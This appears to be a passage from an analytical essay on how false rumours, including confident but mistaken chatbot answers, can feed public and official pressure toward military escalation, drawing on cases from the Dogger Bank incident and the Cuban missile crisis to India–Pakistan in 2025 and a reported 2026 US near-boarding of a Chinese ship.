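In the Cuban missile crisis, rumours created domestic pressure that led President Kennedy to issue a threat. Kenneth Keating, a Republican senator, publicised rumours in 1962 that the Soviet Union was deploying missiles in Cuba. US intelligence considered this highly improbable, but on 4 September Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive missiles appeared there. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later said they had issued the warning to satisfy domestic politics, not because they seriously expected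 the missiles.

Keating turned out to be right. On 16 October, after the discovery of the missiles, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said the previous month that the United States didn't care. A leader who doubts a rumour may therefore still make a threat to quiet the people who believe it, and that threat can make it harder to back down later.

During the Cuban missile crisis, public pressure seems to have ruled out doing nothing, but it did not force President Kennedy to attack. Even before the public learned of the missiles, 70% of Americans wanted tougher action against Cuba, though not war. Robert Kennedy told his brother that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and the president agreed. Yet the president chose a naval blockade and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

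A leader who makes a threat over a false rumour can back down once the rumour is disproved, an option Kennedy did not have. The Reagan administration threatened Nicaragua over Soviet MiG fighters, then backed away after realising that the Soviets were not sending any. A public that cares mainly about good policy should be relieved that the reason for the threat is gone. But people have to believe the correction, which is harder if newspapers and chatbots are still repeating the rumour.

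### Why secret foreign help is a special case

A rumour about a secret airlift is hard to dispel partly because states do intervene in secret. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) argues that they often do so to keep a war limited, and that their rivals may help to conceal it. The book covers the period from the Spanish Civil War, in which Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union intervened covertly, to the early 2000s.

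According to a review in Lawfare, Carson sees two main threats to keeping a war under control. Hawkish politics at home can force leaders to answer a provocation, and adversaries tend to assume the worst about each other's intentions. Secrecy helps with both by protecting leaders from demands to retaliate and by suggesting that the intervening state cares enough to act but wants to avoid an open challenge.

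Carson's main example is the Korean War, also the subject of his article *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015). Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea, and American officials who knew about it kept quiet. The secrecy let Moscow help its allies without openly entering the war and let Washington avoid public demands to strike the Soviet Union. Either government could have ended the secrecy by announcing the Soviet role.

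A false confirmation could have the same effect as an exposure of this kind, even if no foreign power had intervened. People would hear that a foreign power had joined the war, and their leaders would face the demands that secrecy normally prevents. In some ways this is harder to manage than a true exposure, because the accused state cannot calm the crisis by withdrawing forces it never sent. A government that truthfully denies that foreign pilots are involved also sounds the same as one that is hiding them.

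A government facing a false rumour, however, can tell the truth without admitting that it tolerated an intervention. It can publish flight records or invite reporters to the airfield. The United States could not have been as open about Korea without exposing the secret it was helping to keep.

Which state is accused probably matters too. Wang and Hsu (2025), in *The enemy behind the scenes*, argue that people use their country's main enemy as a shortcut for judging complicated events abroad, and that even invented signs of its involvement can change opinion. They studied China after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when state media blamed the war on the United States. They surveyed people twice, starting when the war began, and found that this message increased support for the invasion, especially among less nationalistic citizens.

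Their evidence is observational, and Chinese state media faced little competition from other accounts, an advantage a chatbot's answer lacks. Still, the finding suggests that a rumour about a familiar enemy could change opinion more than the same rumour about a country people rarely think about. PsyPost's *Conspiracy theories can significantly influence public support for war* reports related research on stories that a foreign nation is secretly plotting harm. The researchers reasoned that such stories provoke fear and reduce empathy, which makes aggression easier to justify.

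### What a denial does

In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) tested part of the case for secrecy by asking whether people want less retaliation when an attacker denies responsibility, even if the evidence contradicts the denial. In three survey experiments, Americans read a fictional report that foreign ships had attacked US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two. Everyone saw evidence of who was responsible. Some then read that the accused government had denied responsibility, and others read that it had admitted responsibility.

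Bloch and McManus combined support for condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and war into one 100-point scale. The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* gives the exact differences:

| Accused state | Respondents | Evidence of responsibility | Fall in support for escalation after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 954 | Independent observers | 13.7 points |
| Qatar | 477 | Independent observers | 20.4 points |
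| Iran | 492 | Ships' crews, satellite images, intelligence from several governments, news investigations | 3.0 points |

The last result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. In the first two experiments, doubt about who was responsible explained more of the fall than either concern for the country's reputation or a sense of insult. It accounted for about 32% of the fall when the accused was Iran and 60% when it was Qatar, whose denial people probably found more plausible.

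Denials therefore seem to calm people largely by leaving room for doubt, and strong evidence removes much of that doubt. A chatbot's confirmation, with links attached, could also reduce doubt. But the evidence in the third experiment was far stronger than a chatbot's reply, and none of the experiments tested a false accusation. They also concerned an attack on the respondents' own country, which is a greater provocation than an arms delivery to its enemy.

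The results are partly reassuring, because a state accused of an airlift that never happened will normally deny it, and in these experiments even a false denial reduced support for escalation when the evidence was moderate. But the effect may depend on the scenario. Pischedda and Cheon had earlier found no significant difference between the effects of a Russian denial and admission after a fictional explosion at a NATO base.

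A more recent experiment complicates Carson's argument. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked cadets at the US Military Academy how they would respond to cyberattacks and attacks by proxy groups, which states can deny involvement in. The cadets were more likely to favour escalation after these attacks than after attacks that were hard to deny, but they chose milder forms of it. If the public reacts similarly, news of secret foreign help might lead to demands for a limited strike or more sanctions before demands for war. Cadets may one day advise on such decisions, but they are not typical voters.

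### False beliefs that reduce support for action

A false belief about a war can also make people want their government to do less. Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian (2026), in *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions*, ran survey experiments on 24 February 2022, the day Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and in February 2024. They randomly showed respondents false Russian claims about the origins of the war, and fact-checks by American political leaders. Only some of the claims reduced support for sanctions against Russia and military aid to Ukraine. The most emotional claims were particularly likely to change people's views on policy.

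These claims were meant to justify the invasion, so it makes sense that people who accepted them wanted to punish Russia less. A rumour that a rival has secretly armed an enemy could make people want to punish the rival more, or frighten them into wanting to stay out. The finding about emotion suggests that a report of foreign pilots bombing a school would change more minds about policy than one about a cargo plane crossing a border at night.

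A leader's own words can add to public anger. In an experiment in the summer of 2022, 1,687 Pakistani social media users were presented with a fictional Indian missile attack that had killed five soldiers and five civilians. Each then read an escalatory or de-escalatory message, written as a tweet or a press release, from a prime minister belonging to their preferred party. The wording drew on examples by serving Pakistani security officials, whose tweets were more emotional than their press releases.

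An escalatory tweet raised support for retaliatory strikes by 0.22 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with a calming tweet. An escalatory press release raised it by 0.08, compared with a calming press release. The escalatory tweet also modestly increased willingness to join street protests and made people slightly worse at remembering how many had died. Because the tweets and press releases differed in both wording and format, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

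All the respondents learned the same facts about the attack, so the experiment does not test rumours. But it suggests that a leader who repeats a rumour in an angry post could increase the pressure the rumour creates. Leaders may know this. Narendra Modi last tweeted about the February 2019 attack on Indian soldiers at Pulwama a week before India's air strike on Pakistan, and that tweet did not name Pakistan. Pakistan's prime minister used his tweets during the same period to call for dialogue.

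### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a useful test because false reports were common, both countries had nuclear weapons, and large audiences were following events closely. It began after gunmen attacked Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India first struck Pakistan on 7 May, and a ceasefire followed on 10 May after last-minute American diplomacy.

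*The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* (Khan, 2025) summarises an analysis of 1,200 social media posts. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, where Khan is a researcher, conducted the analysis. On X, only 73 (about 17%) of the 437 posts containing misinformation had Community Notes. The false material included AI-generated videos of political leaders conceding defeat, screenshots of news articles that did not exist, and footage from other wars.

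Newsrooms made some of these stories more credible. Khan describes a pattern in which a false claim spread on X until a journalist saw it in a feed or an internal chat. The newsroom reported it, sometimes in prime time. Users then posted the broadcast back on X, where it looked like professional confirmation. Several Indian outlets used footage of a 2023 naval drill to claim that the Indian Navy had attacked the port of Karachi. Pakistani journalists shared a clip from the video game Arma 3 that supposedly showed Pakistani jets deep inside Indian airspace.

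A chatbot could enter this loop at several points. A journalist might ask one about a clip before broadcasting it, or a viewer might ask afterwards and get an answer that cites the broadcast as its source. Grok, as already described, made similar mistakes that week. However, Khan does not trace any of the broadcasts to a chatbot, and the loop did not need one to work.

To Indians, the Karachi report was news of a victory, which gave them nothing to avenge but may have led them to expect more victories. In Pakistan, the report of an attack on a major port could have produced demands for revenge, but the government could quickly find out that the port was undamaged. The government would have had more trouble disproving a rumour that a third country was secretly helping India.

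The Karachi claim was circulating by 8 May, the day after India's first strikes, so it cannot have caused them. It could have influenced later decisions. Khan writes that such stories "embolden military responses, and close off diplomatic exits", but she offers no evidence that they changed either government's plans. The ceasefire on 10 May shows that diplomacy was still possible.

Some people did punish restraint. Many Indians who had believed the reports of military dominance struggled to understand the ceasefire. Social media users abused the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, and his daughter, and he locked his X account. This looks more like anger at stopping too soon than punishment for a broken threat. The abuse targeted a senior official, and it came after the government had already agreed to the ceasefire.

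None of this proves that public pressure had no influence. Ministers might have ordered a larger strike, or delayed the ceasefire by a day, because they feared such a reaction. To show that, historians would need records of what ministers discussed, or evidence that a military plan changed after a particular false report and that nothing else explains the change better. The public events of May 2025 show that false reports can raise expectations and make a ceasefire unpopular, but not that they prolonged the fighting.

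### A threshold model

A simple model helps to explain when a change in public belief could alter a decision. Suppose that a leader escalates when:

a × p > w

Here p is the share of the public that believes the rumour, and a is the political damage the leader would suffer from restraint if everyone believed it. The net damage from escalation, w, includes military losses, foreign reactions and any backlash against war at home, minus whatever the leader expects to gain. The leader escalates once p exceeds w ÷ a.

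If a is 10 and w is 6, the threshold is 60%. A rise in belief from 40% to 45% increases the political penalty for restraint from 4 to 4.5, which is still below 6, so the leader's decision doesn't change. A smaller rise, from 58% to 62%, crosses the threshold. The penalty increases from 5.8 to 6.2, and the leader escalates.

Chatbots would probably be responsible for only a small part of any rise in public belief. If 5% of the public received a false confirmation and one in five of those people came to believe the rumour because of it, belief would rise by one percentage point. With a threshold of 60%, that would change the leader's decision only if belief already stood between 59% and 60%. Nobody knows the actual threshold, but if it is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 80%, a one-point rise within that range has a 2.5% chance of crossing it.

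The threshold can also be impossible to reach. If w is 12 and a is still 10, the leader holds back even when the whole country believes the rumour. Many real crises may be like this, since leaders have often held back after attacks that everybody knew were real.

The model treats w as fixed, but a rumour of foreign involvement could change it. A leader who believes a major power has joined the enemy will probably expect a longer and more dangerous war. If that raises w from 6 to 9, the threshold rises from 60% to 90%. A leader who knows the rumour is false has a different reason to hold back, because bombing an airfield with no missiles on it brings little military benefit. The rumour can therefore increase public pressure and also make the leader more reluctant to give in to it.

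The model also leaves out leaders' power to shape opinion. Before India's war with China in 1962, the Indian public got its strategic information from the government and assumed that India would win. According to Snyder and Borghard, Prime Minister Nehru already held hawkish views, and public opinion did not force him into them. They also describe survey experiments by Levendusky and Horowitz, in which presidents who abandoned a threat suffered much less political damage when they could point to new information. Proof that a rumoured shipment never existed would be new information of this kind.

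Chatbots may weaken that power by giving people another source of information. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev, 2006) models citizens who judge policy from the statements of their leader and the opposition, who both have political motives, and from media that may be noisy or biased. A chatbot that searches the web adds another noisy source, and a government can't easily correct the chatbot's answers during a crisis. Authoritarian governments have more control over what people read. Wang and Hsu describe campaigns that rally the public when it is unsure and others that calm it when it becomes too angry.

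Some leaders may welcome a false rumour. Wang and Hsu cite the Bush administration, which exaggerated the links between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda to build support for invading Iraq in 2003. When a government already wants to act, public belief in the rumour reduces the backlash at home. In the model, this lowers w instead of raising the cost of restraint. Historians could mistake this situation for public pressure, because in both cases the public believes a false story and the government then escalates.

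Finally, p gives equal weight to everyone who believes the rumour. Some believers want restraint, and others hardly care. A small group of party donors or protesters may also matter more to a leader than millions of quiet voters. Leaders cannot observe p directly. A four-day conflict may end before anyone conducts a reliable poll, so leaders have to judge the public mood from television, colleagues and social media, where the angriest people may be the easiest to hear.

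## How false reports reach leaders and their staffs

A false report can reach a government without first changing public opinion. An official may read it or get it from a chatbot. A journalist or junior staff member may repeat a chatbot's answer until nobody remembers where it came from. A government may also expect an attack because it sees a rumour angering the public in a rival state, even if nobody in that government believes the rumour.

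How officials interpret a report depends partly on what they already expect. Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that decision-makers tend to fit incoming information into their existing theories and images. He did not think this foolish, since nobody can interpret ambiguous evidence without some prior idea of what it might mean. The danger is that people count evidence as support for their view when it fits other explanations equally well. A freighter landing at night could be secretly delivering arms, but it could also be delivering fruit. Such evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change anyone's mind.

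### Leaders who use chatbots

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said he did not give them security-sensitive information. Withholding such information addresses the worry about leaks, but in a crisis the chatbots' answers may be the greater risk.

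Other senior officials have also consulted chatbots. Earlier that year, New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In October 2025, Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately" and that he was using AI to help him make better decisions.

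A year later, the senior Democrats on two US House committees questioned President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations and requested a closed-door briefing on topics including document retention, vendor contracts and cybersecurity safeguards (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Their questions are weaker evidence of what a leader does than Kristersson's own account. But document retention matters here because without a record of the conversation, nobody can establish afterwards whether a chatbot's answer influenced a decision.

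None of these accounts describes a leader asking a chatbot whether foreign troops had joined a war, but a leader who uses one every week for second opinions might well do so, especially late at night with no adviser present. A prime minister who already suspects the third country might ask how many missiles it has delivered, and chatbots often accept such false premises. The same suspicion would also make a vague or badly sourced answer seem convincing.

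### A nuclear warning over a fake story

False online reports can mislead ministers even without chatbots. On 20 December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented threat by Israel's defence minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent ground troops to Syria. Three days later Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, wrote on Twitter that Israel had threatened nuclear retaliation over a presumed Pakistani role in Syria and had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.

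The story made an obvious mistake by attributing the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left the defence ministry in May. But Pakistan does not recognise Israel and has long regarded it as hostile, so an Israeli threat fitted what a Pakistani minister might expect. Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter that Yaalon had never made the threat, and Asif then wrote that Pakistan's nuclear programme was only a deterrent. Neither country is known to have moved any forces.

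A chatbot might have helped Asif by pointing out that Yaalon was no longer the minister, or it might have found AWD News and repeated the threat with a link. Either way, Asif could have asked his own ministry before he posted. The correction was quick because Israel's government saw the tweet and knew what its ministers had said. A rumour about a third country's secret shipment would be harder to settle, because neither of the two governments in the crisis would know firsthand whether it was true.

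### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which relies on four unnamed sources.

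The error began when an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), published by the shipping news site gCaptain. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the format of an ordinary intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

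Two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding. The ship continued on its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026).

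CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It was also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), from the Chinese-language edition of the state-run newspaper Global Times (环球时报), reports that people familiar with the military's AI systems told CNN the model was probably a commercial one under another name. That would be unsurprising, since the Pentagon gave its staff a version of Google's Gemini through an internal site in December 2025. The public and military products may therefore share the same underlying model and some of its weaknesses.

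Schuler notes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply either, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), from IANS, reports that by 22 September three senior senators had demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations. Their demand shows that they took the reports seriously, but it does not confirm the details. Having four sources makes the account more credible than having one, but all four may have learned of the incident from the same internal account.

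The case differs from one involving a public chatbot. The chatbot drew on classified material, which probably made its conclusion more credible and certainly made it harder for outsiders to check. The user was an intelligence analyst, whose job includes judging whether evidence supports a conclusion. The analyst's report went to people who could send aircraft, while a member of the public who gets a false answer can do little more than post it.

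Expectations may have contributed both to the answer and to its acceptance. The United States was at war with Iran and had long accused it of seeking nuclear weapons. Many industrial goods, including some pumps and high-strength metals, have both civilian and nuclear uses, so even an accurate manifest could be ambiguous. An analyst looking for supplies bound for Iran's nuclear programme would have had little reason to doubt an answer that identified some.

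The Maritime Executive writes that the commanders received a report formatted like any other and treated it as accurate. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, not the command that runs operations in the Middle East. Officers planning the boarding may therefore have had little but the report itself to judge by, since they may never have met the analyst or known how the analyst wrote it.

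One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That is possible, but a boarding would not necessarily have led to war. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of confrontation, a search in a Saudi port found none. China was angry, but there was no fighting. But China had agreed to that search, and armed troops boarding without permission would have carried a much greater risk of gunfire.

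The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence services can make this kind of mistake without AI. Some Chinese social media users made a similar point about the 2026 incident, accusing the US military of blaming AI for its own failures, according to 环球时报. A human analyst did accept the answer, and a human could have misread the manifest unaided. But AI let the analyst produce a finished report quickly, and the report's polish hid how little work had gone into it. According to Geo News, CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community and warned that pressure to work faster could lead more analysts to accept AI's conclusions without enough checking.

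The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable and reliable. But according to Schuler's summary, military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, and share no standard for verifying the systems' output. In this case the final check worked, but only after the aircraft had taken off.

### Claims that lose their origin

Ordinary office work can hide the source of a claim as effectively as a military report format. In the missile example, a press officer in the prime minister's office asks a chatbot about the airfield and writes in the morning summary that, according to reports, a delivery has taken place. Another official copies the sentence into a briefing and cuts "according to reports" to save space. By noon an adviser tells the prime minister that the missiles have arrived. The prime minister has no way of knowing that the claim rests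 on one chatbot's answer, even though nobody has lied.

An ambassador may then mention reading about the same delivery in a newspaper. A prime minister who expected the third country to stay out would probably ask whether both accounts came from the same post on X, but one who expected it to intervene may not think to ask.

Journalists' retellings of the Chinese ship story show how easily details change. CNN attributed the remark about almost starting a war to one source. Two days later, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the English edition of Global Times, attributed it to CNN's "sources". The Chinese edition reported that the ship had supposedly been taking the parts to Iran, although AFP noted that CNN had not specified its destination. Both changes are small and may be innocent, but they make the story sound better supported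 or more complete than it was.

A government's false stories can also mislead its own officials. *Retweets to Midnight* (Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas, 2020) describes an example from the work of arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis. Official Russian sources spread false stories that the United States could convert its missile defence sites in Poland and Romania to hold nuclear missiles aimed at the Russian leadership. Russian arms control negotiators came to believe the stories and cited them as evidence that the United States had broken existing agreements.

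Lewis's example predates today's chatbots, which could make this mistake easier to make. One ministry might plant a story about foreign troops, which websites then copy. If a diplomat from another ministry in the same government later asks a chatbot about the troops, the answer may cite those copies, and the diplomat would have no reason to suspect that the story came from their own government. If the story also matched what the diplomat already thought of the enemy, even a colleague's warning might not make them doubt it.

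### Reading the other side's public

A false confirmation can affect even a government that knows it is false. In the missile example, the leaders of the state that has supposedly received the missiles know that none have come, but they see that millions of people across the border believe otherwise and are demanding an air strike. They disperse their aircraft and move air defences to the airfield in case the strike comes. The other government, which had doubted the rumour, now sees new activity at the place where the missiles are supposed to be.

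That activity is ambiguous, since a state would guard the airfield whether it had missiles there or only expected an attack. But a government that has spent two days hearing about missiles is likely to think of missiles first. The rumour would then seem better supported, although nobody had found new evidence for it.

Jablanski and colleagues note that officials monitor the social media messages of foreign leaders and their subordinates, partly to work out what the leaders intend. Public protests can also indicate a government's intentions. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that China's government allows some nationalist protests and stops others, which helps show foreign governments how firm it intends to be. It allowed protests in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001 after an American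 spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided.

A government used to reading protests this way could easily misread anger caused by a rumour. Jervis suggested that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. A wave of angry posts that began with a misread flight map might therefore look like a campaign to prepare the public for war. If some posts quoted a chatbot made in the rival state, suspicious officials might even wonder whether the chatbot's developer was taking part.

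Suppose a rival's public is visibly angry before 90% of attacks and during 60% of crises that end without one. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a government that put the chance of attack at 10% should raise it to about 14% when it sees such anger. That might justify a higher state of alert but hardly a pre-emptive strike. If the government knows that the anger comes from a rumour the rival's leaders did not start, it should raise its estimate by less. Some increase may still be warranted, because the anger may put pressure on those leaders to act.

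There is no documented case of chatbot answers causing escalation in this way. Such a case would be very hard to identify, because a chatbot's influence would be mixed with that of the original posts, television and politicians' speeches. This route has the least direct evidence of all those by which a false answer could reach a government's decisions.

### The argument of *Three Tweets to Midnight*

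*Retweets to Midnight* is the opening chapter of *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a book about social media and nuclear crises from Stanford's Hoover Institution. It begins by imagining the Cuban missile crisis with today's technology. Amateur investigators might have found the missile sites in commercial satellite images and published them on 12 October 1962, four days before Kennedy learned of them. Disgruntled Pentagon officials might have leaked the proposal to invade after he had rejected it. Kennedy would have been under more pressure to act, with less time to think.

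Jablanski and colleagues argue more generally that social media spreads large amounts of information quickly, and that false claims are easier to produce than to correct. Social media also encourages what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls fast thinking, which relies on intuition and suits everyday decisions better than nuclear ones. Leaders use the same platforms, and repetition makes claims seem truer to them too. When their own services and their supporters tell them different things, they may struggle to tell which is right. Jablanski and colleagues warn that the result could be a hasty attack, but also confusion and inaction.

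The book came out in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and chatbots change part of its argument. A leader with too much to read can now ask a chatbot for one short answer. That may be a real improvement over information overload when the answer is good, but a leader who gets a wrong answer no longer sees the conflicting reports that might have prompted a second look.

Much of this is conjecture. The Cuban scenario is imaginary, and the psychological research mostly concerns how individuals think, not what cabinets do. Jablanski and colleagues acknowledge that the causal mechanisms need more study, and that applying such findings to public opinion is "suggestive, but not dispositive". Social media may reveal people's existing opinions more than it changes them.

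A strong counterargument is that leaders know much more than the public does. They have intelligence services that can photograph an airfield or intercept a pilot's radio, advisers who can argue with them, and private channels for asking another government what it is doing. In the actual Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had aerial photographs, six days to deliberate in secret before he addressed the public, and a private channel through his brother to the Soviet ambassador.

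The case of the Chinese ship is evidence for both sides of this argument. The false claim came from inside the American intelligence system, which was supposed to protect commanders from such claims. But the same system also caught the error, using records that the public could not have seen. Intelligence services probably make leaders less likely to believe a rumour from social media, but also give their own errors much more authority.

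### When leaders cannot check

The protections also vary between states. The United States could probably find out within hours whether a large cargo plane had landed in Iran. Many smaller states have no reconnaissance satellites and limited ability to intercept communications. They can buy commercial images, but these may take time to arrive, and cloud may hide the runway. Otherwise they depend on an ally, which may be slow to share what it knows or may want them to draw a particular conclusion. Meanwhile, their officials may be reading much the same websites as the public, or asking the same chatbots.

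Private channels can fail during a crisis. On 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still holding out in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which revealed the call a week later, the president's staff had bypassed some of the usual checks because of the tension.

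Mukherjee had not made the call, and he denied making it when Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, contacted him after hearing of the threat. Pakistani officials insisted that the call had come from a number at India's foreign ministry. Dawn later reported that Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant convicted over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, had made the call on a mobile phone in a Pakistani prison.

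Zardari had good reason to expect an Indian threat, because the gunmen had come from Pakistan and India had mobilised its army after an attack on its parliament in 2001. The crisis made a rude call from Delhi far more plausible than it would have been in a quiet week, when his staff would probably have called back to check and exposed the hoax. A third government helped because both sides would talk to it.

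A working phone line is of little use if nobody uses it, and the dangerous period is before the call, when each side has to guess. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately, and India did not publicly admit the accident until two days later. In May 2025, by contrast, the two armies' operations chiefs spoke by telephone on the day of the ceasefire, although their governments had expelled each other's military advisers less than three weeks earlier.

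Even a prompt call to the enemy may not settle a rumour of foreign military involvement, because the enemy would deny receiving missiles whether or not they had arrived. The government would also need to reach the third country that supposedly sent them, and that country might have no hotline or no ambassador in the capital, or might be unwilling to discuss its cargo flights. A small state in that position on the first night of a crisis would be the most vulnerable to a confident answer from a chatbot.

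## What earlier false reports of foreign forces led to

Before chatbots existed, agents, allies and newspapers gave false reports of foreign forces to people who could order a response. The consequences ranged from twelve minutes of gunfire in the North Sea to a mobilisation that ended in war. Such reports did most harm when they came from a trusted source and matched what decision-makers already feared or wanted. Somebody usually disproved the reports quickly, but that helped only if the decision-makers cared whether they were true.

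### The Dogger Bank, 1904

In October 1904 Russia, then at war with Japan, sent its Baltic fleet to the Pacific. Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky feared that Japanese torpedo boats would attack before he left European waters. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, he heard rumours of such boats from several sources while off Norway and sailed a day early because of them.

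*Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (1905), a dispatch from the US ambassador in London, gives the findings of an international commission of admirals that reconstructed the night of 21 October. A Russian transport, the *Kamchatka*, had fallen behind with engine trouble. At about 8 pm it fired on a Swedish vessel and several unidentified ones, and at 8.45 it radioed that it was "attacked on all sides by torpedo boats". Rozhestvensky calculated that the reported boats could catch up with him at about one in the morning.

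At about that hour his lookouts saw a green rocket, then an unlit vessel that seemed to be heading towards them. In the beam of a searchlight they took it for a torpedo boat. The rocket was a signal from a British fishing fleet to its trawlers. The Russians fired for ten to twelve minutes, killing two fishermen, wounding six and sinking a trawler. They also hit one of their own cruisers, the *Aurora*.

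Shortly before, another Russian division had met the same trawlers. Its admiral turned a searchlight on the nearest ones, saw that they were harmless and sailed on. Rozhestvensky's lookouts had searchlights too, but they had spent three hours under orders to watch for an attack.

Most commissioners concluded that there had been no torpedo boats and that the firing was unjustified. The Russian commissioner disagreed, insisting that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent. The majority still thought Rozhestvensky's standing orders reasonable, because he had no way to verify the warnings from his government's agents.

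Britain was Japan's ally, and the killings caused a public outcry. The Royal Navy prepared to stop the Russian fleet. France, which was on good terms with both Britain and Russia, helped to mediate, and within about a week the two countries had agreed to hold an inquiry. Russia later paid about £65,000 in compensation.

### The French air raids of 1914

In *Germany's Declaration of War with France, 3 August 1914*, the German ambassador in Paris accused French airmen of trying to destroy buildings near Wesel and bombing the railway near Karlsruhe and Nuremberg. The German chargé d'affaires, Haniel, claimed in a telegram to the US State Department that France had attacked German territory several times since 1 August (*The German Chargé d'Affaires (Haniel) to the Secretary of State*, 1914).

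According to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Germany declares war on France*, the claim that French aircraft had bombed the area near Nuremberg had already proved false when Germany declared war. Prussia's envoy in Munich had reported on 2 August that nobody had confirmed the bombing. Germany's ambassador in Paris, Wilhelm von Schoen, later explained that his instructions had arrived garbled and that he had written the declaration from the parts he could read.

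Germany's war plan required a rapid attack on France through Belgium, and on 2 August it had demanded that Belgium let its army through, so the supposed air raids were not why it decided on war. But the German government had good reasons to present itself as the victim, because it wanted the Social Democrats to support the war and Italy had promised to help only if Germany was attacked. Historians still disagree about who was most responsible for the First World War, but there is no serious case that the false reports of bombing caused it.

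### The May Crisis of 1938

On 19 May 1938 rumours spread that German troops were moving towards Czechoslovakia. Most of the reports came from Czechoslovak intelligence. Germany had annexed Austria two months earlier and was encouraging unrest among the German-speaking minority in the Sudetenland, Czechoslovakia's border region. The British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told Parliament that Germany had denied the rumours on 20 May and again the next day (Hansard, 1938).

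Czechoslovakia nevertheless called up one class of reservists and five classes of specialist troops, according to Hermann's *Vom „Anschluß“ Österreichs zur Maikrise* (2011). Britain and France warned Germany of the danger of a wider war.

Some of the apparent confirmation was very weak. The Spectator (1938) reported that the Germans had held up a train from Brussels to Prague at Aachen and detained its English passengers, some of whom told the British ambassador in Berlin. The magazine took this as confirmation of the troop movements, but Aachen is on the Belgian border, at the other end of Germany from Czechoslovakia. British military attachés drove through the areas where the movements had been reported and found no sign of an army preparing to invade. By 23 May the tension had eased.

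Hermann lists four historians who believe that German troops did move near the border, but notes that most reject this. Units were certainly travelling between Germany and newly annexed Austria, and observers may have misread these journeys. Time's *Second Sarajevo* reported that German officials told the British ambassador any movements were normal transfers from winter to summer quarters.

The origin of the reports is also uncertain. The historian Igor Lukes has suggested that they may have been Soviet disinformation, possibly meant to start a war between Germany and the Western powers. Lukes (1996), in *The Czechoslovak partial mobilization in May 1938*, called the affair a mystery "(almost) solved". The publisher of Krämer (2014), *Hitlers Kriegskurs, Appeasement und die „Maikrise“ 1938*, presents it as one of the greatest remaining puzzles in the lead-up to the Second World War.

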